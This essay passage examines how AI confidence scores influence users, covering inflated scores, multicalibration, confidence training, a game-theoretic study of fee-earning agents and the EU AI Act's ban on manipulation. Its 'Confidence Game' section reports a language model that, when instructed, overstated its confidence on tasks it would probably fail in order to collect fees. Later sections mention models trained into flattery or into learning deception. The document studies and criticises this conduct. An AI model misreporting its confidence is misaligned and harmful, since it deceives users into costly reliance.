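The labels in Smith and colleagues' experiment did protect people. Participants who saw them moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 for the others. A warning should reduce the chatbot's influence like this when its aim is harmful. But a buyer who finds out about the 86% may also ignore the AI when it is right and she is wrong. If she becomes suspicious of AI advice in general, honest apps will lose her trust too.

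## Confidence fitted to the user without becoming false

The same prediction can have several true confidence scores, as in the example of the diesel and petrol cars, so a designer can choose one for its effect on users without saying anything false. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) propose choosing among true scores based partly on how confident the user already is. They wanted to explain why people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated scores, as in the Stanford experiment.

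### How a calibrated score can mislead a sensible user

Their argument assumes only that the user is consistent. If she would reject a car given her own level of worry and the AI's estimate of the risk, she would also reject it if either were higher and the other stayed the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision rule like this monotone. They prove that an AI can be perfectly calibrated and still leave every monotone rule worse than the best possible rule.

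It is easier to see this if the app displays the chance that the car will need a major repair within a year, instead of the chance that its prediction is right. Suppose the app works from the mileage and service history and shows either 20% or 40%. The buyer reads the same papers, takes a test drive, and says whether she is worried. These are the results for 200 invented cars:

| The buyer is | The app displays | Cars | Needed a major repair | Share |
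|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Worried | 40% | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Not worried | 20% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Not worried | 40% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The app is perfectly calibrated, since 20 of the 100 cars scored at 20% needed a repair and 40 of the 100 scored at 40% did. The buyers' worries are informative too. But among the cars whose buyers were worried, those scored at 20% needed repairs more often than those scored at 40%. This could happen if many buyers worry about high mileage, which the app's score already reflects. If a car's papers look good and the app shows 20%, a buyer who is still worried has probably heard something wrong with the engine.

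If buying a bad car and rejecting a good one are equally serious mistakes, she should walk away whenever the risk is above 50%, which happens only when she is worried and the app shows 20%. No monotone rule allows this, because she would have to reject a car at 20% and buy one at 40%. The best monotone rule here is to buy every car, which is the right decision for 140 of the 200 cars. The best rule of any kind is right for 144.

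Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this problem can remain even when the AI displays the exact probability given all the data available to it, because the user may have information that the AI doesn't have.

### The alignment error

To measure the problem, take two groups of cases, and suppose that the user's confidence and the AI's confidence in some outcome are both at least as high in group 2 as in group 1. The outcome should then be at least as common in group 2. The maximum alignment error is the largest amount by which any such pair breaks this rule:

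MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | A = a, H = h) − P(Y = 1 | A = a′, H = h′)], over all h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′

Here Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs, A is the AI's confidence that it will, and H is the user's. In the table, the error for the worried buyers' cars at 20% and 40% is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

If the error is zero, some monotone rule does as well as any rule can. Otherwise, the loss from using the best monotone rule is at most a fixed multiple of the error. When a right decision scores one point and a wrong one scores nothing, the multiple is 2.5, so the limit in the example is 0.375 points per decision. The actual loss is 4 decisions in 200, or 0.02 points per decision, so the guarantee is very loose.

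The alignment error depends on the order of the AI's scores, not their size. The Stanford formula keeps that order as long as a is above zero, so it leaves the error unchanged. Better alignment therefore can't be why inflated scores helped in that experiment.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also examined 15,063 answers that 471 Americans had given to the Stanford team's four tasks. They found almost no misalignment on the city photos, but an alignment error of 0.298 on the census questions. The city photos were also the only task on which people with AI advice did better than the AI alone. This fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and the two researchers asked for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

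### Multicalibration

Their remedy is multicalibration, which calibrates the score within several groups of cases as well as overall. Here, the cases are grouped by the user's own level of confidence. The app first asks for the buyer's opinion, then looks up past cars that had a similar original score and a buyer with the same opinion. It displays the share of those cars that needed a major repair.

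In the example, the app would display the last column of the table. A worried buyer would see 60% instead of 20%, or 45% instead of 40%, and an unworried one would see 10% or 20%. Anyone who walked away from risks above 50% would make all 144 right decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that, in general, the alignment error must be small if the scores are close enough to the true rates within every group.

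Each new score is true of cars like this one, as long as "like this one" includes the buyer's opinion of the car.

### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, then guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red, and could change their guess. Unlike the Stanford and Singapore participants, they learned the result of each of the 24 rounds.

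The researchers varied the alignment error by controlling which cards players saw. Each AI estimate applied to two kinds of pile, one redder than the estimate and one blacker, so the estimates were right on average. One group saw a misleading selection, with extra black cards from the redder piles and extra red cards from the blacker ones. Another saw an exaggerated selection, with extra red cards from the redder piles and extra black cards from the blacker ones. A third saw a random selection. A fourth saw the misleading selection with multicalibrated estimates, computed from the games of 302 other players. Each group had about 100 people.

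| Cards shown | AI estimates | Maximum alignment error | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Exaggerated | Original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Random | Original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Misleading | Multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The calibration errors come from the preprint, where Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) note that the correction barely changed them. Of the three groups with original estimates, the one with the worst alignment had the best calibration, so a designer who checked only calibration would have missed the problem.

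The researchers counted how often players finally chose the colour that was more common in the pile. Among players who started with the wrong colour, those who saw the random or exaggerated selection corrected themselves at least 15 percentage points more often than those who saw the misleading one. Players who started with the right colour kept it one or two points less often. Multicalibration raised both rates by an estimated two points. The evidence for that gain was strong for players who started with the right colour, but only about 2.6 to 1 for those who started with the wrong one.

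A designer can't expect recalculating scores to produce the 15-point gain, because the groups being compared also saw different cards. In the better-aligned groups, the AI also disagreed with players' first guesses more often, so it had more chances to correct them. Only the two groups with the misleading selection show the effect of changing the estimate alone, which was a gain of two points.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from more data or a finer correction. They may be right, but they corrected the estimates using the exact share of red cards in every pile, and most designers would have no such figure. The designer of a car app, for example, would know only which cars had broken down.

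The theory also explains little of the 15-point difference. The preprint reports that the best monotone rule was almost as good in the misaligned groups as in the others, though players' actual results differed more. So players in the misaligned groups must have done worse mainly for some reason other than the lack of a good monotone rule.

### Learning when to trust the score

Even if a good rule exists, the user has to find it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, May 2026) showed mathematically that alignment can make the search easier. The paper measured regret, which is how much a learner loses while learning compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start.

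Let |H| be the number of levels of the user's confidence, |B| the number of possible AI scores, and T the number of decisions. Without alignment, any learner's regret in some situations grows at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × T), because she may have to learn what to do for each combination of confidence level and score separately. With perfect alignment, she only has to find one cut-off score for each level of her own confidence, and a simple method keeps regret at most proportional to √(|H| × T × log T). With four levels of confidence and ten scores, she has to learn four cut-offs instead of what to do for each of 40 combinations.

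The researchers replayed the card-game and Stanford data to several learning algorithms. Those that looked for cut-offs did better than one that treated every combination separately, except on the census questions, where the true rate didn't rise steadily with the AI's score. They did better even in the misaligned card-game group, so perfect alignment isn't necessary. But people may not learn the way these algorithms do.

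The proof also assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer. A car buyer who walks away never learns whether the car would have broken down, and she buys too few cars to learn much from the ones she does buy. A dealer who inspects cars every day and hears from customers afterwards would have a better chance of learning.

### Which objections survive

A multicalibrated score avoids the main objection to showing 86% instead of 70%, which was that the higher number was false. On Noggle's account the designer isn't manipulating buyers, because she isn't trying to give them a belief she regards as faulty. She can also explain the method on the screen without undermining its effect, because a buyer who learns how the app arrived at 60% has no reason to correct the number, unlike one who learns about the 86%. The buyer could also enter the same car twice, once as worried and once as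 not, and watch the score change. Being able to check the score this way meets much of what Bovens asks for.

The designer has to explain the method. Buyer E adds the AI's score to her own opinion in log-odds, but a multicalibrated score already includes that opinion. If she puts the risk at 60% and the app displays 45%, adding the two gives 55%, and she decides not to buy because she has counted her own opinion twice. Without an explanation, the new score would again harm a buyer who had used the old one correctly.

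Another difficulty is that two people can now see different scores for the same car. Suppose a husband is worried about a car, his wife isn't, and the original score was 20%. He sees 60% and she sees 10%. Both scores are true, because they describe different sets of past cars, but neither gives the risk for a car that worries one of them and not the other. The couple might reasonably suspect that the app just shows each of them a score that matches their opinion. The original score was less informative for each of them, but they could discuss it more easily because they both saw the same number.

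A designer can steer people with a true figure, as the campus drinking campaign did. Past cars can be grouped in many ways, and a designer who wanted to discourage buyers could try 20 groupings and keep the one that gave the most alarming scores. Grouping by the buyer's opinion is easier to defend, because it adds relevant information and the designer can choose it before she knows which way the scores will move. Hausman and Welch could still object that she has shaped the buyer's choice when she might have left the score alone, but this objection is much weaker when the buyer is weighing true evidence for herself.

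Multicalibration also does little to help buyer H, who would still halve the score's log-odds and treat a true 60% as about 55%. The method accounts for what users know about the car but doesn't correct how they interpret percentages.

### Changing the user's confidence instead

Another approach leaves the AI's score alone and changes how confident the user is in her own answer. H is 65% sure of her answer and treats the AI's 70% confidence as about 60%, so she would switch to the AI's answer if her own confidence fell below 60%.

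Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues explored this with 121 people in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025). Participants read short summaries of companies' calls with investors, predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall, and then saw an AI's prediction. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

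| The AI was | Participant less confident | Participant more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| Wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that shaping self-confidence could improve performance by nearly 50%. That number is the relative difference between two rates of accepting good advice, 27.9% and 41.2%, and doesn't measure how often people are right. It also assumes perfect control over people's confidence, and the researchers didn't test any intervention that changed it.

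The table suggests a more serious problem. If confident people behaved like unconfident ones, they would accept good advice 13 percentage points more often, but bad advice 22 points more often. To help them, a designer would have to lower their confidence only when the AI was right and raise it when the AI was wrong, but a designer who could tell the difference could correct the AI instead.

Takayanagi and colleagues suggest changing people's confidence by rewording the text they read. Participants were more confident after reading a positive or negative version of a summary than a neutral one with the same facts, although the strength of the wording correlated only weakly with confidence (0.22). Rewording requires no effort from the user, but it does little to respect her autonomy. It is close to the doctor's slanted wording that Hansen and Jespersen condemn, because it changes the reader's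 confidence in herself for reasons unrelated to her skill. H's 65% confidence in herself was accurate, so a designer who lowered it to 59% would have replaced her false belief about the AI with one about herself.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) took the more honest approach of trying to make people's self-confidence accurate. In one experiment, 241 people predicted incomes without AI help. Some had to think of reasons they might be wrong, some placed small bets on their answers, and some first did a practice session that showed them the right answers and when they had been over- or underconfident. Thinking of reasons and practising both improved calibration, but betting didn't. People found thinking of reasons more demanding than the other methods.

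In the final experiment, 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and about half of them did the practice session first. Those who had practised rejected good advice less often and their final answers were more accurate, but they showed no significant change in over-reliance. They were also more accurate before they saw any advice, at 78%, so some of the benefit may have come from extra practice at the task.

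Practice also made people more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced their errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

Ma and colleagues think their approach protects autonomy better than nudging people through the interface. That seems right, because users receive true information about themselves and still do the weighing themselves. The training takes users' time and requires past cases with known answers. It may also be hard to persuade people that they need it. In the experiment without AI, people without training had the worst-calibrated confidence, but rated its accuracy higher than people who had practised or thought of reasons did. This kind of training also wouldn't help H, who judges herself correctly but misjudges the AI.

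### Boosts

H needs to learn what 70% means. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) uses "boosts" for interventions that build people's competence to make their own choices, rather than steering them towards a particular one. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills*, the approach assumes that people can make much better decisions than is often supposed. This is more hopeful than Thaler and Sunstein's emphasis on predictable mistakes.

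A boost for H might use 20 of the AI's past predictions, each displayed at 70%. She would make her own prediction for each car, then see that about 14 of the AI's had come true, compared with perhaps 13 of hers. If the lesson worked, she would give full weight to the next prediction displayed at 70%. E could skip the lesson and still see a true score.

This method is better for H's autonomy than any of the others. She knows what the lesson is for, can refuse it, and can apply what she learns to weather forecasts, medical risks and rival apps. Waldron said he would prefer this kind of help to a nudge.

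The effort that boosting requires is harder to judge. Hertwig claims in his slides, *Boosting good decisions*, that people's competences can be boosted "without prohibitive costs". That may be true of a skill people use every week, but someone who buys a car every eight years may not want a lesson in probability, and could forget it before the next purchase. The closest evidence here is Ma and colleagues' practice session, which was much like a boost and reduced under-reliance. But it taught people about their own accuracy, so it doesn't show that a lesson in reading an AI's confidence score would work as well.

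Hertwig also thinks that boosts and nudges can complement each other. For example, the app could offer the lesson by default, with a button to skip it. Some buyers like H would skip it and go on rejecting good advice, and a designer who had ruled out false scores would have to accept that.

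## A provider that is paid when users rely on it

Libertarian paternalism assumes a choice architect who wants people to be better off by their own judgment. A company that sells AI advice may also want people to rely on the advice, because it earns more when they do.

The two aims agree up to a point. Suppose the car app earns a fee each time a buyer follows its advice over her own opinion. Its AI is right 70% of the time, and buyer H, who gives its log-odds half weight, is between 50% and 80% sure of her own answers. Raising the displayed confidence from 70% to 84% helps both sides, because she treats 84% as 70% and so follows the AI whenever she is less than 70% sure. Raising it further earns the company more, but she starts giving up answers that were more likely to be right than the AI's. At about 94% she follows the AI every time. Buyer E takes scores at face value, so raising the figure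 above 70% at all helps the company and harms her. Parmer worried about designers who use people's good reasoning for their own ends, and a company that showed E an inflated figure would be doing that.

### The Confidence Game

Fear of losing its reputation might keep such a company honest. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, built a mathematical model to find out how far that fear goes. The model has a user and an AI "agent" that earns fees, which we can think of as the AI and its provider together. Each round has five steps:

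1. The agent privately learns its chance of success on a task, which is high if the task is easy for it and low if the task is hard.
2. It reports either high or low confidence to the user.
3. The user either delegates the task for a fee or does it herself, which takes effort but always succeeds.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If she did the task herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have done.
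5. She updates her opinion of the agent, and the next round begins.

The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest and always reports its true chance of success, or strategic and reports whatever earns the most in fees. She also doesn't know its ability, which is how often it finds tasks easy. The main results are for a two-round game.

### One round with numbers

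In the researchers' example, a completed task is worth 1.00 to the user, doing it herself takes 0.50 in effort, and the fee is 0.10. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.

| Task | User's payoff if she does it | User's expected payoff if she delegates | Agent's fee if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

She should delegate whenever the chance of success is above 60%. The agent wants her to delegate every time.

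Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and that half of all tasks are easy. If every agent reported honestly, she would delegate the 50 easy tasks in every 100 and gain 0.25 on each, or 12.5 in total. If strategic agents always report high confidence, she gets a high report on those 50 tasks and on 25 of the hard ones. A high report then means a 62% chance of success instead of 85%. She still delegates, but her total gain falls to 1.25, a tenth of what it was. She loses even though she knows exactly how strategic agents behave, because some hard tasks now come with the same report as easy ones.

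### Why honest reporting breaks down

In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. A strategic agent has a reason to depart from honest reporting, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

If a user expects every agent to be honest, she takes a high confidence report as proof that the task was easy and blames any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee, fail, and keep its reputation for honesty. Its reputation for ability improves, because able agents find more tasks easy. If able agents find 80% of tasks easy and other agents find 20% easy, a user who began with even odds now thinks there is an 80% chance that this agent is able. An honest low report would have earned nothing and lowered her estimate to 20%.

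If the user expects strategic agents to exaggerate, a failure does count against the agent. In the same example, a high report followed by a failure lowers her estimate that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%, and she won't delegate in the next round. The agent must therefore weigh this round's fee against an 85% chance of losing the next one. If it gives the present round 65% of the total weight, exaggerating brings in 0.065 and costs an expected 0.030. If it gives the present round only 25%, exaggerating brings in 0.025 and costs 0.064, so exaggerating on every hard task isn't profitable. But if the agent never exaggerated, the user would go back to forgiving failures and exaggeration would become profitable again, so the agent ends up exaggerating some of the time.

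An agent's good reputation doesn't necessarily help the user. If she trusts the agent enough to keep delegating after a failure, a strategic agent can exaggerate its confidence on every hard task without risk. In the model, an agent can also understate its confidence so that the user does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. This happens in equilibrium only when she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

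### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues tested how a real AI would play by giving the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI. They told it the rules, its true chance of success (85% or 15%) and the user's current opinion of it, then asked it to report its confidence. They collected 3,999 valid answers across 100 combinations of reputation and weight on the present round. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98% of the others.

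The prompt told the model that it was "strategic", that its report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its fees. The result therefore shows what a provider could get the model to do with such instructions, but not that the model would exaggerate without them. The wording mattered a lot, with the share of hard tasks given a high report ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. Providers can put such instructions in a system prompt, which users never see.

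The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. When the best strategy was to report high confidence on every hard task, it reported high confidence on only 72% of them. Its stated payoffs implied that the user would act on a high report 68% of the time, when in fact she always would. The model would presumably have exaggerated more if this estimate had been more accurate.

Arghal and colleagues also used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, without telling the model its chance of being right. They asked each question once on its own and once as part of the game.

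| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Extra confidence on right answers compared with wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

Overconfidence doubled, but about six of the ten added points came from worse answers, which the researchers couldn't explain. The last row is better evidence of harm to a user, because it shows stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. When the model claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% in it.

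Providers may create the same incentive without meaning to. Developers often train models on users' reactions, and studies have found that this can make models flattering or manipulative. A company could also test several confidence formulas, keep the one that brings the most renewals, and end up with inflated scores without anyone deciding to mislead users.

### How much users would lose

The users in these experiments were hypothetical. Arghal and colleagues calculated how two perfectly consistent users would do if strategic agents reported as the language model had. One user takes every report at face value. The other knows how often strategic agents misreport and responds as well as possible.

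The trusting user lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. The informed user's loss was 71% as large, because the reports no longer carried the information she needed. If honest reports would have been worth $100, the trusting user loses $68. Understanding the agent's behaviour would recover about $20 of that, but not the other $48.

To calculate these figures, the researchers assumed that strategic agents would report high confidence every time in the second round. They didn't test this, and about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss comes from that round. They also assumed that a less able agent would misreport as often as an able one, but in a smaller test it exaggerated less. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The distinction between the two kinds of loss doesn't depend on them and is more useful.

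Two ways of inflating a score differ in whether a user could undo them. The Stanford formula keeps scores in order, so a user who knew it could work back from 86% to 70%. But if a company shows 86% both when its AI is right 70% of the time and when it is right 50% of the time, a user who knew this still couldn't tell the two apart. A company that wants people to follow all of its advice has a reason to prefer the second method, because people most often reject the weakest advice. The Stanford team's fitted curve also raised the weakest scores most, and squeezed them so close together that some of the differences could disappear once an app rounded them to whole percentages.

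### Giving users feedback

Users might also do better if someone changed what they learn and what they gain from being careful. In *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat an AI's stated uncertainty as a signal in a repeated interaction rather than just a label, because its effect depends on how users respond and what happens to them as a result. In their framework, the user sees a recommendation with a signal of uncertainty, and either accepts the recommendation or makes the effort to check it.

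Arghal and colleagues tried this in a pilot study with 180 people. Some choices earned participants a better score than others, and after each item they learned whether the AI had been right. With the feedback and scoring, participants checked more often and blindly accepted roughly half as many wrong recommendations, according to the researchers.

The study used feedback and scoring together, so we can't tell which mattered. The AI's signals also followed a fixed rule, and users would find it harder to deal with a company that changed its scores in response to their caution. Still, checking could recover some of the loss that the Confidence Game treats as permanent. The user in that model can only trust the agent or do the whole task herself. A car buyer can pay a mechanic to look at the engine, which gives her information that an inflated score no longer provides. But checking costs money,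 and a company that earns a fee when buyers follow its advice has little reason to suggest it.

### The power to steer people unseen

Even a company that set every score in its users' interest could do otherwise. Some critics object to this power however well the company uses it. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, calls it alien control, which means one party can influence another's life in ways the other doesn't control.

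The idea comes from republican theories of freedom, especially Philip Pettit's. On these theories, a person is unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, even if they never use it. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff has argued on this basis that merely giving a government permission to nudge reduces its citizens' liberty. His objection still applies when people can opt out or when the nudge takes them where they wanted to go, because even a saver who is happy with her default has no say over the person who set it.

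On this view, interference is acceptable if the person affected controls it. Schmidt gives the example of a man who wants to eat less sugar and lets his partner limit his choices by keeping the key to the sweet cupboard, on the understanding that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice.

Schmidt thinks that citizens can control a government's nudges in a similar way. They must be able to find out which kinds of nudge it uses and why, and then to recognise particular cases with reasonable effort. This is his version of Bovens's "watchful person". He points out that governments already affect our choices in less visible ways. Few car buyers know how safety rules shaped the car they are buying, but they could look it up. He would accept some loss of effectiveness for the sake of openness.

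Citizens also need democratic control, through elections, courts, regulators and campaign groups that can challenge a policy. They don't have to use it all the time, just as a rider whose horse is already going the right way can leave the reins loose and still be in control.

Schmidt then applies the objection to private companies, which rarely explain their marketing methods and answer to shareholders more than to customers. He argues that people who worry about alien control should therefore want more public nudging to contain private nudging. A government could replace a company's nudge with its own, as with health warnings on cigarette packets. It could also require better defaults, such as stricter privacy settings, or leave the company's nudge in place and add a label to counter it. Sometimes the threat of regulation would be enough.

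This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only states are dangerous, but he compares governments as they would be with good controls to companies mostly as they are. An app is also easier to leave than a country, though that doesn't help much with confidence scores, because a user has to notice that something is wrong before she has a reason to leave.

Schmidt's defence of public nudging doesn't justify inflating a score either. He sets aside policies that involve lying or deceit, so a health ministry couldn't use his argument to defend showing patients 86% when the true figure was 70%. His argument does support public action against a company that inflates its scores. For example, a regulator could make the car app print "Predictions shown at 86% came true 70% of the time" beside its scores.

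### Telling a helpful shift from a self-serving one

Two companies might both show 86% for predictions that are right 70% of the time. One has found that most of its users are like H and wants to help them, while the other wants more fees. A buyer would see the same number in both apps and do equally well with either.

Stanford HAI suggests that uncalibrated scores work partly because they fit people's idea of confidence, in which someone may have to be "pretty sure" before others take their opinion seriously. That may be true, but a company that cared only about fees could give the same explanation.

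Knowing whether the company ever lowers a score would be more informative. Some people follow AI advice too readily, and a designer who wanted to help them would show them less than 70%, even though the company would lose fees. A company that only raises scores is probably not trying to correct its users' mistakes. It would also help to know what the company measured when it chose the formula. If it counted good purchases, it had a reason to stop near 84% for buyers like H, but if it counted how often people followed the advice, it had a reason to go on to 94%. An individual buyer can't see any of this, so an outside auditor would have to compare many users' scores and read the company's test results.

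How a company earns its money is easier to find out, and changing it could remove some of the temptation to exaggerate. A money-back guarantee isn't enough, because in the Confidence Game an agent that kept its fee of 0.10 only when it succeeded would still expect to make 0.015 by exaggerating on a hard task, and nothing from an honest low report. If it also had to pay 0.02 for each failure, it would expect to lose 0.002 by exaggerating. This leaves out the effect on its reputation, and tasks with a chance of success between 15% and 85% would need a larger penalty. But users could rely on such a penalty without knowing anything about the company's motives.

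Users could also control the adjustment themselves, like the man with the sweet cupboard. The app could show true scores by default and offer to adjust them for buyers who know they give AI advice too little weight. H might accept, and E could keep seeing 70%. H would have to avoid correcting the number in her head, which could be hard once she knew about the adjustment. She would also need someone to check that the company had raised her scores only as far as she had asked, because 94% would look as normal to her as 84%.

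## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act sets out when manipulation by AI is illegal. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The elements of the ban

The ban applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Its wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has five elements:

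1. The system deploys subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
3. They distort it by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
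5. The result causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A display is illegal under this ban only if all five elements are present. Element 4 does little to distinguish manipulation from other influences, since good advice and successful nudges also change what people decide. The technique, the impaired ability to decide and the harm are the main distinguishing elements. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't use the word "nudge", so showing that a display is a nudge doesn't help a provider.

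### How the Commission reads it

The AI Act doesn't define manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the European Commission offered definitions in non-binding guidelines in February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively. The Commission has since translated the guidelines, but its page lists no revised version.

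*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describes a deceptive technique as one that presents false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in a way that undermines their autonomy. An AI system that displays 86% confidence in predictions that come true 70% of the time presents false information, and its designer wants people to act on it.

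The Commission treats accidental errors more leniently. It says that a chatbot that incidentally makes things up may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. By the same reasoning, an AI that is overconfident because of how it was trained may not be legally deceptive. A designer who raises the score on purpose can't call the error incidental. The answer is less clear for a designer who discovers the overconfidence in her records, sees that it helps and leaves it alone.

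The definition of manipulative techniques comes closest to describing ordinary nudging. The Commission says these techniques are typically designed to exploit cognitive biases or other weaknesses, and a pension default that relies on inertia resembles this description. But the technique must also undermine people's autonomy, and its effect must be substantial. The Commission places "lawful persuasion" outside the ban and says that material distortion involves a degree of coercion, manipulation or deception that goes beyond it. This explanation is partly circular because it relies on the idea of manipulation to distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion.

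The Commission looks to EU consumer law for guidance and notes a Court of Justice ruling that even accurate information can mislead if it is presented in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. A designer who picked the most alarming of several true scores would have reason to worry about that ruling.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later amended the AI Act. It added two bans to Article 5, alongside the existing ban on manipulation. They cover AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and apply from 2 December 2026.

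### Three inflated scores

A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. How Article 5(1)(a) applies to confidence scores is therefore a matter of interpretation, and a court could disagree with any of what follows. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

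Suppose a car app shows 86% confidence instead of 70% and its buyers make better decisions on average. A hospital uses the same formula for an AI that advises doctors, and some of them make serious mistakes. Another car app raises its confidence scores to 94% because it earns a fee whenever buyers follow its advice.

| | Helpful car score | Same formula in a hospital | Car score inflated for fees |
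|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive technique | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Impaired ability to decide | Unclear | Probably, for doctors who take it at face value | Probably |
| A different decision | For some buyers | For some doctors | For many buyers |
| Significant harm | Unclear | Likely | Depends on what buyers lose |

#### The helpful score

The designer of the helpful app would probably begin with buyer H, who gives AI advice too little weight. If H now relies on the AI about as much as she should, it seems odd to say that the score has impaired her ability to decide. But the Commission's idea of an informed decision includes knowing the relevant information and, among other things, how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. The figure H sees is wrong, and she doesn't know that someone chose it to influence her. The answer therefore depends on whether an informed decision means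 one based on true information or one that gives the evidence its proper weight, which the text of the ban doesn't specify.

For buyer E, who reads percentages correctly, the impairment is easier to see. The Commission tells authorities to consider the "average" individual in the group the system affects. In consumer law, this is a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which sounds more like E. The test isn't statistical, so the designer couldn't win just by showing that most of her buyers resemble H. But the Court of Justice has accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions, so the average consumer could still resemble H. Authorities may also look at particular individuals when the average is difficult to use.

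The designer's best defence is that the harm is not significant. Suppose a wrong decision about a car costs the buyer €5,000. When the displayed 86% makes E give up an answer she is 75% sure of, her chance of being right falls by about 12 percentage points, which costs her about €600 on average. An authority might not consider that significant. But the Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, and among 1,000 buyers in her position there would be about 120 more wrong decisions, each costing the buyer €5,000.

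Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to "that person, another person or group of persons" and contains no rule for subtracting benefits to others. The designer could still argue that buyers like H gain more in total than buyers like E lose. A court might consider those gains when deciding whether the harm was significant, but the designer would be unwise to count on it.

#### The same formula in a hospital

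Now suppose a doctor is 75% sure that a patient needs an urgent operation. The AI predicts that he doesn't and displays 86% confidence, although it is right 70% of the time. The doctor changes her mind and sends the patient home, and he nearly dies.

The patient never saw the score, but the ban covers harm to "another person". The ban is therefore broader than the philosophical debate about paternalism, which mostly concerns people whose choices affect their own lives.

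The ban can apply even if the designer has good intentions. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that its provider means to keep people healthy, but that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous exercise. The ban applies if a user could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result and the provider took no suitable precautions.

Causation is harder to establish. In the Singapore experiment, people switched to the AI's wrong answers about 50% more often when its scores were inflated. If doctors reacted in the same way, the inflation would account for about a third of their switches to wrong answers, but nobody could tell which ones, so a patient who sued would struggle to prove that it had affected his case. An authority enforcing the ban has an easier task because the Commission requires only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, even if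 the harm hasn't happened yet. A randomised comparison of true and inflated scores could provide evidence of that link.

The provider's foresight and precautions matter too. A designer who had tested the score on doctors, found no increase in serious errors and kept checking would have a much better case than one who had copied the formula from a car app. The harm seems likely enough for the ban to cover the careless designer. The wording does not make clear whether it also covers the careful one if her score saves ten patients for every one it harms.

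#### The score inflated for fees

The company that wants fees clearly aims to change what buyers do, and it can't claim that showing 94% corrects anyone's reading of the number. The ban still wouldn't apply if nobody suffered significant harm. An app that exaggerated its confidence in film recommendations might waste thousands of evenings without coming near that threshold. The car company is more likely to fall under the ban because buyers can lose far more.

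Letting software choose the formula may not protect the company. The Commission says the ban can cover AI systems that learn deceptive techniques without anyone intending it, for example because deception improves their performance in training.

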